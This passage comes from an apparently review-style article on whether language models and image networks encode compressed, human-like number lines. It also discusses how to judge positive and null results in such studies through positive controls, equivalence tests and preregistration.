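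Anceresi and colleagues repeated part of this work in Italian, with digits as well as words. They used fastText, which learned a vector for each word by predicting the word from those around it. They included the numbers up to 19 except 1 and 6, because *uno* also means "a" and *sei* also means "you are". The distance between two numbers' vectors correlated with the difference between the numbers at 0.86 for digits and 0.85 for words.

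So text that no one wrote to teach arithmetic still contains a good deal of information about the order of numbers. It is less clear that the order is compressed. On these 17 numbers, the distances on a perfect logarithmic line would correlate with the numerical differences at 0.88, so a correlation of 0.86 could come from a logarithmic line or from an evenly spaced line with some noise. Simply knowing whether two numerals have the same number of digits would give 0.67. (Neither calculation is in the study.)

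Spelling may help with the number words, because fastText builds a word's vector partly from five-character strings, and the Italian words for 11 to 16 all end in *-dici*. But the digits have no such endings and did just as well.

### Training on altered text

All this evidence is correlational. The models all learned from text in which numbers have roughly the same skewed frequencies and appear in similar contexts, so nobody can tell from these models which property produced the spacing, or whether either did. Cacioli acknowledges this and says researchers would need to train models on altered text to find out.

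Fu and colleagues have done that for a different property of numbers. Besides replacing numbers at random and swapping them between documents, they restricted how much of the text a model could use at once. In some versions, the model could connect only a few numbers with one another, and in others it received the text in very short pieces. The table shows how well a linear probe then read a number's last digit, from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

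| Training condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| Up to eight numbers connected | 77 |
| Up to two numbers connected | 53 |
| No numbers connected | 45 |
| Text in pieces of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Text in pieces of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 29 |
| Numbers replaced at random | About 0 |

A model that never saw two numbers together still scored 45, so the surrounding words carry much of the information, and other numbers add more. The information also seems useful, because the model trained on the original text later learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers.

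The last digit, however, is almost unrelated to a number's size. A model could encode that 31 and 831 end in the same digit without having a number line. Fu and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could measure the spacing of the 1,000 number embeddings in each one without new training. The model trained on random numbers would be especially informative because its training data had the usual number frequencies but no meaningful contexts. If its numbers were still spaced logarithmically, frequency alone would be enough to produce that spacing.

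The opposite experiment would change the frequencies and keep the contexts. Researchers could repeat or leave out documents to make versions of the training text with α at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, then train several models on each. If resolution follows frequency, the fitted exponents should be about 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, respectively. If the spacing stays logarithmic in every version, the compression must come from something else, most likely context. Frequency and context are hard to separate completely because documents full of large numbers tend to be about money or populations, so researchers would have to match topics as closely as possible. No one seems to have published this experiment with a measure of spacing.

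### Number lines from photographs

Training on images can also produce these effects. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, trained an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories. The task didn't require counting. After each epoch, or pass through the photographs, they showed the network pictures of one to nine items and measured how similar its vectors were for different numbers of items.

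The table gives their correlations for the distance and size effects, and the share of variation (R²) that the ratio curve explains. The last two rows, which are not from the study, show what perfect number lines would score if the researchers used all 36 pairs individually.

| | Distance | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
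| After 10 epochs | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| After 90 epochs | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Evenly spaced line | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

The size effect is a better test here than in the studies of language models because Wang and Varma define size as the average of the two numbers. Across these pairs, that average has no correlation with distance, so an evenly spaced line scores zero. The trained network's scores are fairly close to those of the logarithmic line on all three measures. Its ratio score is also above the 0.79 average that Shah and colleagues found for their six language models in 2023.

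If the similarities are cosines, as in the study's test of geometric shapes, they can make evenly spaced numbers look compressed. Pictures with more items also differ in other ways, such as total area or the amount of empty space. Wang and Varma used six sets of pictures that control for different visual properties, but no single set can control for them all.

Training mattered, because the effects were almost absent after only one epoch. The network saw no text, so the frequency of numerals did not compress its number line. But small groups of objects may be more common than large ones in photographs, and efficient coding could apply to those groups too.

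### A cause of human effects, or a trace of them?

If text alone were enough to produce a compressed number line, people could in principle learn theirs from language, but that would not show that they do. Anceresi and colleagues' vectors come from about 11 billion words of text, which would take a person more than 80 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Infants and animals also tell quantities apart without language, so text cannot be the origin of the approximate number system. Text more plausibly influences how adults compare digits and number words.

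People's compressed number lines could also shape how often numbers appear in text. Dehaene and Mehler considered several explanations for why large numbers are rarer in language, and favoured a psychological one in which people represent large numbers less precisely, so they use them less often and fall back on round ones. If so, the compression in text reflects the number lines of the people who wrote it, and a model that learns it has copied a human habit.

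People's sense of number could shape how they write, and the writing they read could also shape how they process numerals. The best evidence that frequency can be a cause is Krajcsi and colleagues' experiment with new symbols, in which a size effect appeared only when the symbols for small numbers were more common. But the students learned those frequencies from comparison trials, not from reading.

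Anceresi and colleagues found that vectors for digits predicted response times in digit comparisons better than vectors for number words did, by odds of about 8 to 1 on the usual conversion of their scores. If text merely recorded a single number line that people use for every notation, the two sets of vectors should have predicted digit comparisons equally well. For comparisons of number words, the two sets predicted response times about equally well, but only the word vectors significantly predicted accuracy.

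That is modest support for a causal role, and it rests on 21 pairs of numbers in one language. It also conflicts with an earlier study by Ren and Libertus (2024), which Anceresi and colleagues discuss. In that study, the ratio between two numbers predicted comparisons of number words better than word vectors did, and the vectors did not predict comparisons of digits at all. The vectors may have been poorer because the study used an older method and only about 10 million words of text. But they were also tested against the ratio between the numbers, not just the difference.

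Anceresi and colleagues suggest testing children, whose exposure to language grows with age. If language is a cause, vectors should predict children's comparisons better as they get older. Another test is to compare languages. If language is a cause, speakers should process a number faster than its size would suggest when it is unusually common in their language for a cultural reason, such as being thought lucky.

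## Which results would support the claim, and which nulls would undercut it

A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rival. The same rule applies to null results. The more likely a model with a number line would be to pass a test, the more a null result on that test counts against a number line in the model being studied.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model is as likely to have a number line as not, and two researchers test it. If the model has a line and can do the task, either test detects the line 90% of the time. Otherwise, each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The two tests differ only in r, the probability that the model can do the task at all. If the model has a line, the probability of a null is

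P(null | line) = r × 0.10 + (1 − r) × 0.95

and if it has no line, the probability is 0.95.

| Invented test | P(null) with a line | P(null) without a line | Chance of a line after a null | Chance of a line after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most models cannot do the task (r = 0.1) | 0.865 | 0.95 | 48% | 73% |
| Proven readout (r = 1) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 10% | 95% |

If most models fail the task for reasons unrelated to whether they have a number line, a null result lowers the probability that a model has one only from 50% to 48%. A null result from a readout already shown to work lowers it to 10%. The weaker test can still support the claim, since a positive result raises the probability to 73%.

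### Nulls that leave the question open

If a model makes no mistakes, its accuracy can't show whether it finds close pairs harder. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* had a registered rule that its hypotheses about accuracy would be declared "not evaluable" if accuracy was at least 99% or at most 51%, and the rule applied. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, by the same researcher, also had ceiling accuracy in its registered patching test but reported the hypothesis as a failure. "Not evaluable" is the better description, because perfect accuracy supports the claim that a model gives the same answers as people but isn't evidence for or against the stronger claims.

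Other nulls occur because the readout doesn't work. The same version of Mistral failed at digit comparisons in the Weber's-law study, where it chose answers by position, but got at least 99.9% right in the other study. A null caused by this kind of failure undercuts only the claim about the model's answers, and only for that prompt.

The base version of Llama also chose by position, but the strength of its preference still varied with the numbers. The gap between its logits averaged 0.075 for pairs on opposite sides of a digit boundary and 0.061 for other pairs. Both gaps are tiny, but the difference between them was significant, so some information about the numbers may reach the output even when accuracy doesn't reveal it. Scoring rules can also hide why a model failed. When Hou and colleagues gave psychological tasks to 54 models, they counted invalid answers as wrong. This measures task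 performance fairly, but it can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that breaks the answer format.

A test item can also require an ability other than the one being tested, as when models had to convert units before they could compare durations. A null result on such items can't undercut the claim that models use their spacing of durations, because the models may have failed at the conversion.

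Some estimates are too imprecise to undercut any claim. The interval for Qwen's Weber fraction, for example, is consistent both with a model that tells numbers apart much better than people do and with one that can barely tell them apart. Low statistical power causes the same problem. The Weber's-law study had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision only if the correlation had a magnitude of at least 0.56, and perfectly logarithmic spacing would have produced a far weaker correlation on the study's list of numbers.

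### Nulls that count against the claim

A null result undercuts the claim more when numbers are no different from a control, as in AlQuabeh and colleagues' analysis, where random letter strings were also ordered.

A recent control goes further by testing a model trained on no human language. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a 300-million-parameter model only on sequences generated by small random programs. They then showed it examples of three-digit number comparisons, without further training. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger number 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when their ratio was 14 to 15.

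This looks like a human ratio effect, but a very simple rule would produce almost the same figures. Suppose a model compares only the first digits and guesses when they match. If one number is half the other, the first digits always differ, so the model is always right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, they differ in about 35% of pairs, if the numbers are spread evenly, and accuracy is

0.35 + ½ × 0.65 ≈ 68%

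This calculation is not in the study. It shows that a ratio effect in three-digit numerals is weak evidence of a compressed number line, although it doesn't prove that the model used the rule. The experiment also undercuts the claim about origin, because a model can show the effect without learning anything from human text.

If an evenly spaced number line fits the data as well as a compressed one, the result weakens the claim that the model's number line is compressed, but not the claim that it puts numbers in order. A tie is weak evidence against compression over a narrow range, where the two lines are almost indistinguishable, but it would be hard to reconcile with compression over a range such as 1 to 1,000.

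If patching or removing a structure leaves a model's answers unchanged, that weakens the claim that the model uses the structure to produce them, though the structure may still be there. The Weber's-law study's null in the later layers is weak evidence, because the information may already have moved to another token. A null from Kantamneni and Tegmark's method would have been stronger evidence, because removing the helix harmed GPT-J's addition, which shows that their method can detect a representation the model uses.

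If researchers changed the frequencies and contexts of numbers in the training text and the spacing stayed the same, that null result would undercut the claim about origin.

### Does the prompt hide the ability?

The argument that a prompt can hide what a model knows comes mostly from research on grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing the same knowledge. A researcher can check directly whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Answering the question requires the same knowledge of grammar, but the model also has to understand the question and report on its own predictions.

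Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family on predicting words, judging plausibility and judging grammar. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to text with the models' answers to prompts about the same text. Measuring probabilities directly gave better results in nearly every case, and the two measures agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. They concluded that a model's failure on this kind of prompt is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

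Hu and Levy compare this to the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that people can recover from a misreading if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, so its failures reflect what it knows. Hu and Levy answer that worked examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors. They seem to be right, at least for numbers, since all the models Yuchi and colleagues tested got better at comparing numbers in mixed notations after seeing more examples.

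Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested a prediction based on child development. Young children often fail a task because it taxes their memory or attention as well as the ability being tested, and these extra demands hurt older children less. If models are similar, the gap in performance between an easy and a demanding version of a test should be largest in the least capable models. Hu and Frank called this the demand gap and measured it in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

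The gap between the easier and harder methods shrank significantly with model size for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. It stayed fairly flat in the Pythia models. The easier method also revealed abilities earlier in the training of one OLMo model. The pattern isn't universal, but researchers can check for it before attributing a model's failure to the prompt.

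Replies from 2026 question whether probabilities are always the better measure. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether six models infer from "The movie is good" that it is not excellent. The models mostly showed this inference more often when measured by prompts than by probabilities, and the two measures were only weakly correlated, typically at 0.10 to 0.25. But when the models chose between two sentences, the expected answer was always option 1, and the study doesn't describe a version with the order reversed. A model that always chose "1" would have scored 100%, so a faulty readout can make a model appear to succeed as well as to fail.

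Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models on sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis, such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday". He presented each pair of sentences in both orders, which makes his results more convincing. Probabilities did better than chance in every model and better than prompts in the smaller ones. But in some of the larger Gemma 4 models, prompts did better by a wide margin, and the best model reached 95.3%.

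His explanation is that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so the probabilities of sentences with emphasis are low and unreliable. To test this, he marked the emphasis with random symbols instead of capitals or bold type. Accuracy fell more for probabilities than for prompts that offered a choice. Those prompts were significantly more accurate than probabilities in twelve cases, up from five.

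This matters for numbers because people seldom write sentences such as "8 is larger than 3", so the probabilities of these sentences may also be a poor guide. Some tasks have no direct measure. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of an ambiguous "he", which is the same word whether it refers to John or Bill. For number comparison, researchers can use both probabilities and prompts, and a null result is much more convincing if it appears with both.

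### When the readout becomes an excuse

Whenever a model fails a test, a defender of the claim can say that it has a number line but can't express it. If a null result was equally likely whether or not the model has a number line, then so was a positive result, because in each case the probabilities of the two results add up to 1. So anyone who dismisses the null completely would have had to dismiss a success as well.

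The defence can save the claim that a model contains a number line, especially if a probe finds one, but not the claim that the model relies on that line to answer, because a model doesn't rely on a line that doesn't affect its answers.

Anyone who defends the claim by blaming a null result on the readout should have independent evidence that the readout is faulty. The simplest check is a positive control, a question in the same format that the model should be able to answer. If a model correctly picks the larger of a mouse and an elephant, whichever is named first, the format alone doesn't explain why it fails with numbers. When measuring hidden states, researchers could add an artificial number line of known strength to those states and confirm that their analysis detects it.

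If the readout is to blame, a model should also improve when the task is easier to follow. Yuchi and colleagues' small models improved, except when the two numbers were very close. The task format is a less plausible explanation for those remaining errors. Across the seven models, those whose first three layers encoded magnitude better also tended to answer better. Seven models is a very small sample, but the correlation suggests that the errors came partly from the representation.

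Fine-tuning is a weaker check, because thousands of examples can teach a model a new ability as well as reveal an old one.

### Showing that an effect is absent

Even with a working readout, a nonsignificant result doesn't establish that there is no effect, since a small study will often miss a real one. In a very large study, even an effect far too small to matter can differ significantly from chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested what models can report about their own computation, had more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough for this to happen.

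Researchers need to decide how large an effect must be to matter, which statisticians call the smallest effect size of interest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 percentage points because the differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points. It also planned to report results for 3 and 7 points to show whether the conclusion depended on that choice.

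An equivalence test then asks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests, concludes at the 5% level that an effect is negligible if

|d| + 1.645 × SE < Δ

where d is the observed difference, SE is its standard error and Δ is the smallest effect of interest. Suppose researchers compare a model's accuracy on distant and close pairs and choose a Δ of 2 percentage points. The next table uses invented results.

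| | Larger study | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| \|d\| + 1.645 × SE | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Conclusion | No distance effect of 2 points or more | Unresolved |
| Effect detectable with 80% power | 1.7 points | 4.2 points |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the larger study shows that any distance effect is negligible. The last row uses a rule from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which multiplies the standard error by 2.8. At about 95% accuracy, the larger study needs roughly 2,600 independent questions of each kind and the smaller one about 420. The digits 1 to 9 form only 36 pairs, and rewording them many times doesn't create thousands of independent questions, so studies of single digits will usually need a finer measure than accuracy, such as the logit gap.

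*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows the difference between evidence for no effect and an inconclusive result in a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. In one format, with 196 items, the effect of position in a Qwen model was equivalent to zero within 4.5 percentage points, and the data were about 12 times as probable without an effect as with one (Bayes factor). In a multiple-choice format with fewer items, the data could only bound the effect at 15.2 points, and the study reported that result as unresolved.

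Some researchers calculate the margin from the data instead of choosing it beforehand. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the narrowest margin that its data support, which avoids an arbitrary threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does much the same but warns that such a margin only shows which effects the data exclude. The warning is right, because any dataset passes a test if the researcher widens the margin to fit it. Calling an effect negligible requires a threshold justified on other grounds.

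Researchers also need to decide in advance when they will stop testing. Retesting a model takes little effort, so they can easily keep adding prompts until an effect appears. When there is no real effect, someone who checks for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will still find one about 14% of the time. Someone who hopes for a null can stop early, while the estimate is still imprecise. A plan for testing a language model should specify the number pairs, wordings and layers as well as the number of trials, because researchers could vary any of these until they get the result they prefer.

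### What a positive result needs

The best evidence is a confirmed prediction that rival theories contradict, made before anyone has seen the data. For example, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* predicted when people and models would show the usual distance effect and when they would show the reverse, and both effects mostly appeared where predicted. When language models could reason in writing about a new order, 18 of 19 showed the reverse effect, needing more tokens for more distant items. The usual distance effect alone is far easier to produce by accident than both effects in the predicted conditions.

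Researchers should also decide beforehand which human measure the model has to match. In the same study, people who had learned an order were more accurate on distant pairs, but their response times did not change significantly with distance. Researchers could have reported a human distance effect or no effect, depending on which measure they chose.

A compressed number line has to predict the results better than simpler explanations do, on number pairs not used to fit any of them. The main alternatives are an evenly spaced line, the number of digits, shared digits, how often each number appears in text and, for longer numerals, a comparison of first digits. If one of these predicts the results as well, a good fit for the compressed line is not evidence for it.

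The next requirement is a match to people on individual pairs, because the presence of an effect says little about whether it is human-like. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes an equivalence test for the size of the effect. The model matches people if the data allow researchers to reject

|δ(model) − δ(human)| ≥ ε

where δ is the size of the effect and ε is the largest acceptable mismatch. The study suggests an ε of 0.05 for standardised effects, which divide a difference by the variation in the responses.

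A study that put different people in each condition would need about 2,200 people per condition to meet that margin, even if the two estimates came out identical and the model's effect were known exactly. Most experiments on digit comparison have had a few dozen participants.

Standardised effects are also a doubtful scale for comparing models with people, because a model that gives nearly the same response every time can show a very large standardised effect from a trivial difference. A fairer test is how well the model's measure predicts human response times across number pairs, relative to the best prediction that noise in the human data allows. A prediction close to that limit would support the claim that the same pairs are hard for the model and for people.

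Evidence for a shared structure should also carry over from digits to number words and scientific notation. Yuchi and colleagues found that their probes carried over poorly between ordinary numerals and scientific notation, but they point out that many different probes would fit equally well when trained on only one notation. Poor transfer may therefore be a fault of the probe. Researchers could check whether the model's own comparisons show the same order of difficulty in each notation.

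Finally, changing the encoded magnitude should change the answers in the predicted direction, and by more than a random change of the same size. It should not affect unrelated abilities, since damaging a model will usually change its answers somehow. *Geometric and algebraic inference* used interventions on small networks to show that direct comparisons of familiar items depended on the ordered representations, while step-by-step reasoning depended on selective attention. A similar result for numbers would be strong evidence that a model uses its number line to compare them. It would not show that the line came from text in the way people's came from experience, which only training experiments could test.
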